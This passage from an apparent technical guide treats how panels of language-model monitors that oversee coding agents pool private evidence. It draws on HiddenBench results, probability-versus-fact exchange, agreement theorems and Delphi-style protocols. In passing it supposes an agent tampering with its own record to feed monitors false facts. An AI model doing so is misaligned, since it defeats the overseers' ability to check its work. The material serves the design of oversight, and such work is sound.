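GPT-4.1 groups also did worse as they grew. Accuracy after discussion was 51.4% with three members, 32.1% with four and 2.3% with seven. The exact rate of decline is unreliable, because Li and colleagues had only five tasks for each size above four, and groups of six (28.3%) did better than groups of five (18.0%). Part of the decline would occur even if members of larger groups communicated just as well, because each member of a generated task holds one private fact and the answer is supposed to stay uncertain if any fact is missing. If every member states its fact 80% of the time, 51% of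 three-member groups will share every fact, but only 21% of seven-member groups will. The same arithmetic applies when a developer splits one record among more monitors.

### Where the evidence gets lost

To find the point of failure, Li and colleagues changed how members exchanged information on 18 of the tasks. In one version, each member's first message automatically included everything it knew. In another, members talked as usual, and after every round an extra model acting as secretary summarised what they had disclosed.

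| Exchange | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion with a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Both models could use the private facts once they had them, but they failed to bring them up. Asking them to share everything helped much less than forcing them to. The secretary may have helped GPT-4.1 so little because it couldn't summarise facts that nobody had mentioned. Gemini's larger gain from the secretary suggests that its members had disclosed more of the facts but then lost track of them.

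The scores for ordinary discussion are oddly low compared with those on the full benchmark, where Gemini 2.5 Flash groups reached 55.0% and GPT-4.1 groups about 34%. The 18 tasks must have been harder than average or run under different conditions. Forced disclosure would probably have raised scores less on the full benchmark, but scores above 90% leave little doubt that it works on tasks like these.

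In the experiments by Faulmüller and colleagues, most people who had already named a preference still chose wrongly after seeing every fact. The HiddenBench members, by contrast, received every fact in the first round, before arguing for any option. Most HiddenBench facts also help to rule out an option altogether, whereas a monitor's clue usually just makes a fault somewhat more likely. A developer should therefore expect forced disclosure to help, but should not count on 90%.

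All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. The two DeepSeek-V4 models are from 2026, and neither closed as much of the gap as Gemini 2.5 Pro. A still newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did no better. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, ran it on HiddenBench with its reasoning mode off and two rounds of messages. The groups' majority vote was right 24.6% of the time, while the same model was right 89.7% of the time when it had every fact. A separate copy that read the full transcript before deciding was right 25.6% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the model with no facts at all, so reading the discussion made its answers less accurate.

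Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and found large gains from discussion on HiddenBench. They told members that each held a private piece of information, and in each of three rounds they asked every member which of its private facts, if any, to publish. HiddenBench averages one private fact per member, so one decision to publish is usually enough. The difference between the two studies suggests that the protocol matters more than the age of the model, but nobody has run the same recent models under both protocols.

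### Right answers without pooling

Accuracy after the exchange is an imperfect measure of pooling, since a group can answer correctly without relying on its members' private evidence. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided patients' records and disaster reports among several members, and scored what the group knew separately from what it answered. On one set of medical questions, GPT-4o groups answered 87.8% correctly, compared with 94.3% for a model with the full record. But when asked to write down the patient's facts, the groups scored 58.0%, while the model with the full record scored 88.2%. The facts that every member had were enough to answer these questions, so the groups could do well while leaving much of the private evidence unused.

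The main experiment added false facts, some to the shared record and some to one member's notes. On average across seven models and three sets of cases, groups gave the right answer 64.7% of the time, scored 43.1% on reconstructing the facts, and identified the member with the false notes 14.3% of the time. Groups were often right because the question did not involve the false facts. False facts appeared in 14% to 19% of explanations for correct answers and 61% to 72% of explanations for wrong ones.

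Such errors matter when someone uses the record again. The researchers took 100 medical cases in which the group had answered correctly but kept false information in its record, and asked for a broader plan covering diagnosis and treatment. In 43 of them, the plan conflicted with the one that followed from the true record. An oversight panel could likewise pass a coding job correctly but leave a false note about the agent's permissions, which a later panel might rely on.

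A developer can catch some of this by scoring the discussion as well as the verdict. The simplest measure is the share of private facts that appear in at least one message. In the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash discussions, Imel and colleagues found only 1.7% of private facts stated in full. They searched for matching text, which misses paraphrases, so the true figure must be higher. A model that checks each message against a list of the facts would catch more paraphrases, but it also makes mistakes. Counting repetition helps too, because a long discussion may consist mostly of repeats. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), which studies human groups, counts both the private facts that members shared about the best candidate and every mention of a public fact after the first.

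Members may also mention facts and later drop them. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, broke news stories into short factual statements, divided them among members with opposing views, and checked which ones the members' messages still contained after each round. Even when every member could read every other's messages, retention of the most important facts fell to about 32% for GPT-4.1 by the third round, 65% for Gemini 3 and 72% for Qwen 3.5. This measure counts a fact as lost if nobody repeats it in the current round, even if it appears earlier in the transcript, so it is most informative when the person or model deciding will see only the closing messages.

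Mansuri and colleagues measure separately how well a group discloses evidence and how well it uses it. Their pooling rate is the share of rounds in which the disclosed evidence is enough to determine the right answer, and their utilisation rate is the share of those rounds that the group answers correctly. Because groups are almost never right without enough evidence, accuracy is roughly the product of the two. A group that pools enough evidence in 50% of rounds and answers 90% of those correctly has an accuracy of about 45%. A group with the rates reversed has the same accuracy but needs a different fix. On a hiring task that Mansuri and colleagues designed, GPT-4o-mini had the higher pooling rate, and the reasoning models, which think at length before answering, had the higher utilisation rate. The reasoning models tended to disclose facts that supported their own choice and withhold facts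 against it. They would need a rule on disclosure, whereas GPT-4o-mini needs help weighing the evidence that others disclose.

Another check is to remove one decisive private fact and run the case again. If the group still reaches the correct verdict, the verdict did not depend on that fact.

Experiments on people have not fully settled whether disclosure leads to better decisions. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Groups that discussed more private information made better decisions. Decision quality also depended on what members preferred beforehand, but not on how much shared information they discussed. In *The role of information exchange in predicting group accuracy*, Lavery, Franz and colleagues (1999) had 39 groups of three judge how likely each of 36 school dropouts was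 to return, using nine pieces of information per case. On the hidden profiles, groups that discussed more private information were no more accurate, and accuracy depended on how accurate the members had been beforehand.

Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. Winquist and Larson's groups made one choice between two people, and a few new facts could reverse it. Lavery and colleagues' groups made 36 estimates in a row, which gives members good reason to average their first guesses and move on. The later meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, which linked fuller disclosure to better decisions, mostly supports Winquist and Larson. But a panel that assigns risk scores to hundreds of jobs a day has a task closer to Lavery and colleagues', and more disclosure might not improve its scores at all, so the developer should measure both disclosure and the accuracy of the scores.

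### Cases in which the front-runner is right

HiddenBench has a more serious weakness as a guide to design. In a hidden profile, the option that members favour at the start is wrong by design, so a group can beat chance by rejecting its initial favourite without weighing any evidence. By Imel and colleagues' count, 59 of the tasks offer three options and six offer four, so a blind guess would be right about 33% of the time. A group that ruled out its initial favourite and guessed among the rest would be right about 48% of the time, assuming that the favourite is always wrong. The 15 models that Li and colleagues tested averaged 30.1% after discussing the evidence.

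Imel and colleagues showed the extent of the bias by giving a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, different selections of the HiddenBench facts and asking it to decide.

| Facts the model received | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Shared facts only | 5.6% |
| None | 35.4% |
| All | 69.8% |
| Private facts only | 91.3% |

Discarding all the information that the members had in common improved accuracy by 21.5 points over keeping it all. No sensible overseer would do this with real evidence, but it works here because no HiddenBench task contains misleading private facts.

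Protocols that succeed on the benchmark may owe part of their success to this shortcut. Li and colleagues' own two-stage exchange prompts every member for a reason why the front-runner may be wrong, which is a useful prompt on every task in the set. The rule-based controller in *Consilience*, which challenges the leading answer when members are confident but have little new evidence, reached 100% accuracy with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Accuracy fell most when the researchers removed the instruction that calls on members who have spoken least, and removing the challenge had only a modest effect, so the shortcut does not explain all of the controller's success. Not every kind of opposition helps on HiddenBench, since adding dissenters made one model's groups worse.

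In oversight, the verdict a group favors at first is usually right. Nine out of ten jobs in the coding example are sound, and a group that had learned to distrust clean summaries would stop many of them. The developer therefore needs control cases in which distrust leads to the wrong verdict. Lavery and colleagues included "manifest profiles", in which members' first preferences tended to be accurate. Imel and colleagues went further with CrossProfile, a benchmark that keeps the wording of every fact the same but changes which members hold it, so the misleading facts are sometimes the private ones.

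Four kinds of case would cover the main possibilities for the three monitors. The first three use the odds from the earlier example, where the clean summary puts the chance of a fault at 3.6% and each clue multiplies the odds by 4. In the fourth, the shared summary contains something alarming that puts the odds of a fault at 9 to 1, and each monitor has a private, innocent explanation that divides those odds by 4.

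| Shared summary | Private evidence | Chance of a fault, all evidence pooled | Right verdict | Verdict if the group rejects its front-runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Three clues | 70.3% | Stop | Right |
| Clean | Two clues | At most 37.2% | Let through | Wrong |
| Clean | Nothing unusual | At most 3.6% | Let through | Wrong |
| Alarming | Three innocent explanations | 12.3% | Let through | Right |

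If the front-runner is right in half the cases and wrong in the other half, a group that always rejects it gets half the cases right, and so does a group that relies only on the summary. The two-clue case is especially useful because the private facts are misleading. The monitors should disclose both clues and still let the job through, so a group that stops a job whenever someone reports something odd will fail. The case with the alarming summary tests whether the group can use private evidence to clear a job as well as to stop one. Each monitor alone would put the chance of a fault at 69.2% and call for a stop.

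The private facts in these cases are all true. Real monitors may also receive false ones, from a broken log or from an agent that has tampered with its record. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, GPT-4o groups answering medical questions that required private evidence scored 79.7% when all the facts were true and 71.4% when one member held misleading ones. A developer should add some cases with false facts and check whether the other members' evidence exposes them.

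HiddenBench is public, so its tasks may be in newer models' training data. Writing new cases avoids this problem, and an easy way to write one is to change the facts of an existing case. The prompt that generated HiddenBench's tasks includes such a variant of the evacuation story. In this variant, there is no dam, everyone knows that the river is still below the bridge, and private facts show that both routes to North Hill are closed, so West City is the right answer.

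The developer should score each kind of case separately, because one average can hide a complete failure on one of them. With 25 cases of a kind, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Running the same 25 cases again evens out random variation in the models' answers, but it doesn't make up for having so few cases. The developer should also work out what the scores imply for the mix of jobs that the monitors will check. If one job in ten is faulty, a group that catches 90% of faulty jobs and wrongly stops 20% of sound ones will stop two sound jobs for every faulty one.

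## Choosing what members send: verdicts, probabilities or facts

When monitors have to stay separate, the designer must decide what they send. A monitor can send a verdict ("let the job through"), a probability ("12.9%") or a fact ("a test run stopped early"). In the coding job, a reader could not tell from the three verdicts that the monitors had found clues. A reader who knew that the clean summary alone implies a probability of 3.6% could tell this from three reports of 12.9%, but would need the facts to learn what the clues were.

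Facts take up the most room, though, and a sender may not know which ones matter. Probabilities look like a good compromise, but two papers from late 2026 seem to disagree about how good. Exchanging probabilities pools everything the members know in one paper and can pool none of it in the other.

### Verdicts repeat the first member's evidence

The case for probabilities comes from Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*. In their chained-parity task, two members, Alice and Bob, take turns to speak and must choose action 1 or action 0. There are three hidden bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Alice sees b1 and b3, and Bob sees b2. The probability that action 1 is right is

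0.5 + 0.20·b1 + 0.15·b1·b2 + 0.10·b1·b2·b3.

Bob's bit is useless to him at first, because its effect depends on b1.

Suppose that b1 is +1, b2 is −1 and b3 is +1. All the evidence together puts action 1 at 45%, so action 0 is the better choice. If the members exchange probabilities, Alice first reports 70%, because the terms that contain Bob's bit average out to zero for her. Bob infers from the 70% that b1 is +1, adds his own bit and reports 55%. He would have reported 85% if his bit had been +1, so Alice can infer that b2 is −1. Combining this with b3, she arrives at 45%.

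If they exchange verdicts, Alice chooses action 1, and so does Bob, who is at 55%. Bob would have chosen action 1 whichever bit he had, so Alice learns nothing from his message, stays at 70% and chooses action 1 again. Further rounds only repeat the same verdicts.

| b2 | b3 | Probability of action 1, all evidence | Best action | Action after exchanging verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 95% | 1 | 1 |
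| +1 | −1 | 75% | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 45% | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 65% | 1 | 1 |

The table covers the cases in which b1 is +1, and the other half mirrors them. Members who exchange verdicts therefore choose a different action from the one the full evidence favors in a quarter of cases. They still pick the action that turns out right 70% of the time, compared with 72.5% for members with all the evidence, because their errors occur where the decision is closest.

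Shi and colleagues prove both results for any number of bits. Members that exchange verdicts get stuck whenever the first weight is larger than the second. Members that exchange probabilities pool everything as long as different combinations of bits give different probabilities, as they do with weights of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. But with those weights, the tenth bit moves the probability by only 0.05 percentage points. The probability is then a code for the bits, and a member that rounds to whole percentages cannot send the later ones.

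### What makes a member's probability usable

Alice could work out Bob's bit because his 55% meant exactly 55%. A member is calibrated if the things it gives 60% happen 60% of the time. Members who build on one another's reports need more than calibration. Suppose the things Bob gives 60% happen 60% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when Alice has just said 80%, and 45% when she has just said 30%. Bob is calibrated, but his report leaves out some of the information in Alice's. His reports are cross-calibrated with hers if they are also accurate within each group of cases where she has just given the same probability. An exchange is conversation-calibrated if every report is cross-calibrated with the one just before it.

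Shi and colleagues model two ways language models may fall short. A model may overstate or understate its confidence, and it may drift towards whatever the previous speaker said. Either flaw can reverse the meaning of a message. Suppose Bob understates his confidence, moving only half as far from 50% as he should. When b2 is +1, he should report 85% but reports 67.5%. Alice expects either 55% or 85%, so she picks the nearer value, 55%, and wrongly concludes that b2 is −1.

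Designers can correct this distortion by collecting past exchanges with known outcomes and learning what each report implied, given the one before it. In the parity task, this recovers the correct probability exactly if there is enough data. It works because Bob's distorted reports still differ when his beliefs differ. If he said 60% every time, his reports would contain no information about his beliefs.

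### Mazes: raw probabilities did little better than moves

The results with language models were less clear. Shi and colleagues had pairs of models try to solve a six-by-six maze. Each model had a map that hid a random half of the cells, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The pair exchanged four messages before each step, and one wrong step ended the attempt. Four OpenAI models each attempted 30 mazes ten times.

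Exchanging stated probabilities worked slightly better than exchanging proposed moves for GPT-4.1-mini, and about as well or worse for GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. When the researchers recalibrated the probabilities, using a correction fitted on 100 other mazes, the success rate of exchanging them at least doubled for all four models.

Part of that gain comes from the layout of the mazes, which run from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tested a crude rule that replaced a model's report with an even split between down and right whenever the model favoured up or left. For GPT-5.4-nano, this did about as well as recalibration. Recalibration did slightly better for GPT-5, which suggests that some of the finer differences in that model's confidence were useful. Oversight has a similar imbalance if nine jobs in ten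 are sound. A designer who recalibrates monitors should check that the correction does more than make them call fewer jobs faulty.

Another way to get a probability is to ask a model the same question ten times and send the split of its answers. This helped GPT-4.1-mini about as much as recalibration did, but GPT-5.4-nano gained nothing over its stated probabilities. The method also needs ten answers for each message.

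Passing on the sender's full response, including its reasoning, worked even worse. The two models tested this way solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of them alone when it had the whole map. Free-form text can be long and still leave out the facts the reader needs, so these results are not evidence against sending facts. Neither prompt told the sender to include the map itself, which is only 36 characters long and would have given its partner the complete maze.

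### Where perfect probabilities are worthless

Recalibration corrects senders' mistakes, but Chu and Shen ask what is lost even when senders make no mistakes. In their simplest example, a customer orders a connector of type A or B with equal probability, and the supplier delivers A or B with equal probability, regardless of the order. One member knows which type the customer ordered, the other knows which type arrived, and the group must decide whether the customer got the right part.

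The member who sees an order for A knows that half of all deliveries are A, so it reports a 50% chance of a match. It would also report 50% if the order were for B. The other member reports 50% for the same reason. Both members are perfectly calibrated and they agree, but a reader learns nothing from either report. If each had named the connector type it saw, the reader would have known whether the order and delivery matched.

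Chu and Shen measure this with the reporting loss. Let Y be the outcome, S the shared information, U all the private evidence, and P the exact probabilities that the members would report from their own evidence. The reporting loss is the conditional mutual information between the outcome and the evidence, given the shared information and the reports:

I(Y; U | S, P) = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U).

Here H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains. In the connector example, one bit of uncertainty remains after the reports and none after the facts, so the loss is one bit. Recalibration cannot reduce this loss, because P is already exact.

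The loss can also be zero. In a monitoring task, three members each had a sensor reading that was right 70% of the time, and the sensors' errors were independent. Their reports contained all the relevant information, and a formula for combining them recovered the exact joint probability for all 32 possible patterns of readings. The three monitors of the coding job are in the same position, because their clues are independent once we know whether the job is faulty.

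A harder version of the order check added capacity and temperature requirements. Combined probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases (73%) for each of three models, while a reader who received the underlying specifications was right in all 60. Two of the models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, had reported exactly correct individual probabilities, so the errors came from the format. Always answering "no" would do about as well as combining probabilities, since only 18 of the 64 possible pairs of order and product are compatible and "no" is therefore right 72% of the time.

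To see whether the measure predicts real performance, Chu and Shen built nine versions of another task. In each version, two members each had a noisy sensor reading and one digit of a two-digit code that was informative only when the digits were combined. The calculated loss ran from zero, when even the full code was uninformative, to one bit, when the code settled the answer and the sensors were useless. For Qwen3.5-27B, the actual penalty for sending probabilities instead of facts was within 0.03 bits of the calculated loss in all nine versions. The smaller Qwen model's penalty differed more from the calculated loss because the model made more mistakes of its own. Most designers won't know the exact probabilities needed for the calculation, but they can estimate the penalty by comparing a reader given the reports with another given the facts, on cases with known answers.

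### Picking the facts, and asking first

Chu and Shen use "sufficiency" to mean that a format can hold the necessary information. Good communication also needs selection, where the sender picks out the relevant facts, and utilization, where the reader uses them correctly. Their reader failed at utilization when it missed three answers in 25 despite having a complete table.

Selection can fail because the protocol gives a sender too little room. When members discussed the orders in turn under a 64-token limit, the first speaker's share covered only two facts, although three mattered. With Qwen3.5-27B, the temperature requirement was missing from 40 of 60 discussions, and accuracy fell to 53 out of 60. The same model got all the missed cases right when it had the complete facts. In these experiments, senders chose facts by number and a program copied the contents, so a sender could omit a fact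 but not garble it. Monitors could cite log lines in the same way.

Often the sender cannot tell what is relevant because that depends on what another member knows. Chu and Shen gave one member a manual with 16 or 64 error codes, each marked as needing service or not. Another member knew which code the machine was showing. Only seven entries fit within the 64-token limit. Qwen3.5-27B answered 74 of 100 cases correctly when the first member had to send entries without knowing the code, and all 100 when the second member first asked about its code. Asking made no difference when the member with the manual already knew the code.

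Asking a question before the sender reports can reduce the number of bits sent, and the potential reduction grows with the amount of evidence. If the sender must prepare one message that could answer a question about any one of K yes-or-no entries, it needs a number of bits proportional to K. If the question comes first, log₂K bits, rounded up, are enough to specify the entry, and one bit is enough to answer. For 1,024 entries, that is 11 bits in total.

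A compact code can remove the advantage of asking first. The whole 64-entry manual fitted in about 30 tokens when written as hexadecimal digits, and the reader did as well without asking a question. Asking first therefore saves bandwidth when the sender does not know what the reader needs and the evidence is too long to send even in its shortest readable form. It does not save computation. With 1,024 entries, the question and answer took 28 tokens instead of about 244, but the models used eight times as many tokens overall, mostly for reasoning.

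Asking also works only if the members do it. Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges and ended with 35 right answers, compared with 37 when a fixed rule sent whatever fitted. In the 16 cases where both the question and the requested entry reached the reader, the reader was always right. A protocol should therefore reject an empty question and ask for another. In the coding job, the monitor that finds an edit outside the assigned folder could ask the monitor with the command log which command made the edit, since that line of the log might look harmless on its own.

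### Why members can agree and still be wrong

The two papers are compatible, and a much older theory of agreement shows how. It begins with *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), in which Aumann considered two people who start with the same probabilities and then receive different evidence. He proved that if their new probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

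The proof starts with the smallest set of possible situations that is common knowledge between the two people. This set divides into groups that the first person can tell apart, and in every group that person gives the event the same probability, q1. The event's probability over the whole set must then be q1 too. The same argument for the second person shows that this probability is q2, so q1 and q2 are equal.

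Aumann also described how people might reach agreement. Two people know nothing about a coin's bias, and each sees one toss. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. After exchanging these numbers, each can work out the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. But somebody who had seen three heads and one tail would also say 2/3. If neither person knows how many tosses the other saw, they cannot tell how much evidence each number is based on, and they may need several more exchanges to agree.

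Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that such exchanges end in agreement after finitely many steps if the possible evidence is finite. The agreed probability can differ from the one that sharing the evidence would give, as the connector example shows. But they considered such cases rare, and proved that with probability 1 a single step of the exchange gives the same result as sharing the evidence.

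The connector example shows why these cases are rare, and why their rarity should not reassure a designer. Suppose that 51% of orders and deliveries are type A instead of 50%. A member now reports a 51% chance of a match if it sees an order for A, and 49% if it sees an order for B. The other member can infer the order from that number and answer with certainty. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* makes the same point with two dice. If the dice are perfectly fair, the stated chance that both show the same face never changes, but if each face has a slightly different probability, the roll can be worked out from the stated chance. This works only if members are accurate to a fraction of a percentage point and treat a number as a clue to what its sender saw. If a language model rounds both 51% and 49% to 50%, the other member can no longer tell which order it saw.

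The parity task avoids the tie because Alice's first bit, b1, changes her probability without any help. Once Bob hears her probability, he can use his bit to update his own, and his report then lets Alice update hers. If Bob had to report before hearing from her, he would say 50% whatever he held. If the weight on b1 were zero, Alice would also say 50%, and neither would learn anything from the other's report, as with the connector members. Chu and Shen's members reported once, without hearing one another, while Alice and Bob took turns.

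Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, identify a property of the evidence that makes agreement trustworthy. Two pieces of evidence are substitutes if learning one reduces the expected error less when the other is already known, and complements, like the river and the dam in the evacuation task, if it reduces the error more. For squared error, the condition for substitutes is

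error(B) − error(A and B) ≤ error(neither) − error(A),

where error(B) is the average squared error of the best estimate from B alone, and so on. In the connector example, the error is 1/4 with neither fact, 1/4 with either one, and zero with both. Learning the order is worth nothing on its own and 1/4 once the delivery is known, so the two facts are complements.

Frongillo and colleagues prove that members who nearly agree are also close to the estimate they would reach with all the evidence, provided the evidence meets the condition at the start and still meets it whatever possibilities the messages rule out. The guarantee is loose, because to ensure a typical error of no more than 10 percentage points, members must typically agree to within about 0.006 points. Real exchanges may do much better than this worst case, but designers should not use the bound to decide when to stop the exchange.

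The theorem also concerns averages over many cases, so it does not apply to a single moment of agreement. The three monitors agree on 12.9% before any of them speaks. If they reasoned ideally and spoke in turn, the second would take the first's 12.9% as a sign that the first had a clue and report 37.2%, and the third would report 70.3%.

Even a long run of matching reports may not show that members have finished pooling what they know. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) construct a conversation between two ideal reasoners in which each says 25% twice, and then both say 75%. Each repetition gave the listener information because it ruled out situations in which the speaker would have said 0% or 100%. A protocol that stops once the numbers stop changing would have ended that conversation with the wrong answer.

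Language models are not ideal reasoners, and they may not meet the theorem's starting conditions. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* points out that Aumann's proof also assumes common knowledge that both people share a starting point and update from it in the standard way. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) relies on much weaker assumptions. If two members are conversation-calibrated over enough cases, they agree to within ε in all but a share δ of cases after at most 1/(ε²δ) messages. For agreement within 10 points in 90% of cases, the limit is 1,000 messages. If the members exchange only recommended actions and meet a similar condition, the limit falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 messages, with ε now measured in the value of the decision.

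Under these conditions, longer conversations lead to more accurate answers than the members started with, but the members may not use all their evidence. In the parity task, the members agree on a verdict from the start and are still wrong in a quarter of cases.

### Matching the message to the evidence

The designer should have members send facts when they are allowed to share them and the reader can use that much information. Facts can also be shorter than probabilities. In Chu and Shen's monitoring task, three sensor readings took 24 tokens, while the probability reports took about 34.

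| Evidence | Facts can be sent | Facts are too long or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| All members have the same | Verdicts or probabilities, since there are no new facts to send | The same |
| Separate clues, independent once the outcome is known | Facts | Recalibrated probabilities, along with the probability that the shared information gives |
| Facts that matter mainly in combination | Facts, including those that seem unimportant alone | A specific question, then only the fact that answers it |

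If access rules forbid sending even that one fact, they may still allow a member to answer a narrower yes-or-no question. A reader can combine that answer with other evidence in ways that aren't possible with an overall probability of a fault.

Designers who do not know whether the evidence is complementary should assume it is and have members send facts. This wastes some tokens if the clues turn out to be independent, but sending only probabilities can lose everything that complementary facts would show when combined. In the coding job, each monitor should list anything that departs from the task's instructions, even if its own probability estimate is still 3.6%.

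## Ordering the exchange: private statements, anonymous rounds and facts before votes

Members that can send facts can still fail to pool them if one member announces a verdict too early. The three monitors would fail this way if they began by comparing verdicts. The designer has to decide what members write alone, what they see of one another's work, and when they vote. Two established procedures for human groups, the nominal group technique and Delphi, set rules for these steps, and researchers have begun to run both with language models. But most of the tests gave every member the same evidence, so they show little about pooling.

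### The nominal group technique and Delphi

Van de Ven and Delbecq developed the nominal group technique in the early 1970s to remedy the faults of ordinary meetings. Members first work alone and write down their estimates or ideas. They then discuss them, and afterwards each member gives a final estimate in private. The group's answer is the median or some other combination of these final estimates, so the members never have to agree. Researchers also call this procedure estimate-talk-estimate (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010, *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*). In some versions, the group sees every member's written items before the discussion.

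The Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, replaces conversation with writing. Each member answers a question alone and gives reasons. A coordinator summarises the answers and reasons without names and sends the summary to everybody. The members then revise their answers. After two or more rounds, the coordinator combines the final estimates.

| Step | Used in | Cause of failure it addresses |
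|---|---|---|
| Members write alone before any exchange | Both | Sampling, if they must write down facts as well as estimates |
| The group sees every written item before discussing any | Some nominal groups | Sampling, because a private fact no longer depends on its holder speaking up |
| Members see one another's reasons without names | Delphi | Deference to status, and repeating shared facts to look capable |
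| Members give final estimates in private | Both | Bargaining, because nobody has to win the others over |

Neither method addresses the individual preference effect, which Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt found even after a full exchange of facts, and writing an estimate first may make it worse. But the designer can keep the private first step and have members list what they have found without giving an estimate.

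Anonymity addresses a problem that language models may not have. People seem to hold back private facts when they feel a need to impress the group. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* reports that experts, leaders and others whom a group already sees as capable mention more private facts than other members. Among models, a label such as "senior reviewer" might still make other members defer, and there is no downside to leaving such labels out.

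### Evidence from human groups

*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups of people and found that groups with structured discussions shared more information, with a correlation of 0.41 across 13 studies. Sharing private information was also more strongly related to performance in structured discussions (0.46) than in free ones (0.34), although the margins of error overlap. "Structured" covered instructions to share information, warnings to discuss everything before deciding, and formats that made every member take part, so the figures don't show which of these a designer should choose.

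The same meta-analysis suggests which groups need structure most. Groups shared more information when their members were similar (0.22) and when more of them could have found the right answer alone (0.52). So without structure, people share less when they know different things, which is the situation of monitors with separate logs.

The clearest evidence on order concerns when members learn one another's preferences. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, ran four experiments with hidden profiles, in which members hold private information. In the first three, participants worked alone. They read partial information about job candidates, and some also read invented preferences attributed to the other members of their supposed group. Everyone then received the other members' information. Participants who had read the preferences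 were less likely to find the best candidate, even when one of the invented members favoured that candidate. Jarrett (2010), in *Don’t start group discussions by sharing initial preferences*, reports that a memory test suggested these participants had paid less attention to the facts. In the fourth experiment, the same harm appeared in 60 groups of three students who talked face to face.

Participants in the first three experiments did worse even though they received every fact, so forcing disclosure would not have protected them. The designer also has to hold back the votes until the facts have been shared. Mojzisch estimated that in nine out of ten group discussions, members begin by exchanging preferences. Many panels of language models also begin this way, including the debate groups that Tran and Kiela tested, in which each model gave an answer before criticising the other's.

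Members' beliefs about the task also matter. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart (1992) had students read a murder mystery and then discuss it in groups. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to identify the culprit, while others believed they did not. When the critical clues were private, 67% of the groups that believed they had enough evidence named the right suspect, compared with 35% of the others. The groups that expected a solution also spent more of their discussion on the critical clues.

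A designer can't simply tell overseers that every case has a solution. With two clues out of three, even the best possible reader of the coding job's record would put the chance of a fault at 37.2% at most, and promising certainty might push the panel into an unjustified stop. It is safer for the panel to start with questions it can answer from the logs, such as whether the agent changed any file outside its folder, and to estimate the chance of a fault later.

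Asking members to rank all the options might help for a related reason. Hollingshead examined this procedure in *The Rank Order Effect in Group Decision Making* (1996). A group that only has to name a winner can stop as soon as it has a favourite, but a group that has to rank every option must also consider some facts about the others. Ranking adds nothing when the only options are to stop a job or let it through, but it could help a panel choose among several explanations for a fault.

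In the stepladder technique, two members discuss the problem first, then a third joins them, and then a fourth. In the usual version, each newcomer presents a solution before hearing the group's. Rogelberg and O'Connor (1998), in *Extending the stepladder technique*, describe an experiment in which groups ranked 12 items from a crashed plane by their value for survival in winter. Stepladder groups, which spent seven minutes on each of the early stages, produced better rankings than groups whose members all talked from the start. Everybody had the same list of items, so members differed only in their general knowledge. The technique could do harm in a hidden profile, because the first two members might settle on the wrong option before they heard the decisive fact.

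Graefe and Armstrong compared both established methods, nominal groups and Delphi, with face-to-face meetings and prediction markets, and found no statistically significant overall difference in accuracy. In the markets, members traded contracts whose price served as the group's estimate. They assigned 227 students to 44 groups, and each group answered ten factual questions. For example, students learned that 4.1% of the US population was 65 or older in 1900 and had to estimate the percentage in 2000. The average error was 5.6 percentage points for Delphi, 5.9 for nominal groups, 7.1 for markets and 7.2 for meetings. Only Delphi did significantly better than a plain average of the members' first guesses.

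This result has little bearing on monitors that hold separate evidence, because Graefe and Armstrong deliberately chose questions on which nobody was likely to have special information. The members had almost nothing to pool, so a method could not gain an advantage by pooling well. Graefe and Armstrong expected structured methods to gain more where members can tell one another something new and useful. With only 11 groups per method, the experiment could also have missed a real difference of a point or two.

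### Exchange-then-Decide

The strongest test of ordering with language models did use private information. Li and colleagues designed a short protocol, Exchange-then-Decide, for groups of four on HiddenBench tasks:

1. In the first exchange round, each member states one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the current front-runner may be wrong.
2. In the second exchange round, each member does the same again.
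3. In the decision pass, each member summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and then votes.

The protocol does not tell members that their information differs or require them to disclose everything. Li and colleagues ran it five times on each of the 18 tasks they had used to test forced disclosure.

| Model | Ordinary discussion | Exchange-then-Decide |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% |
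| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.3% | 74.3% |

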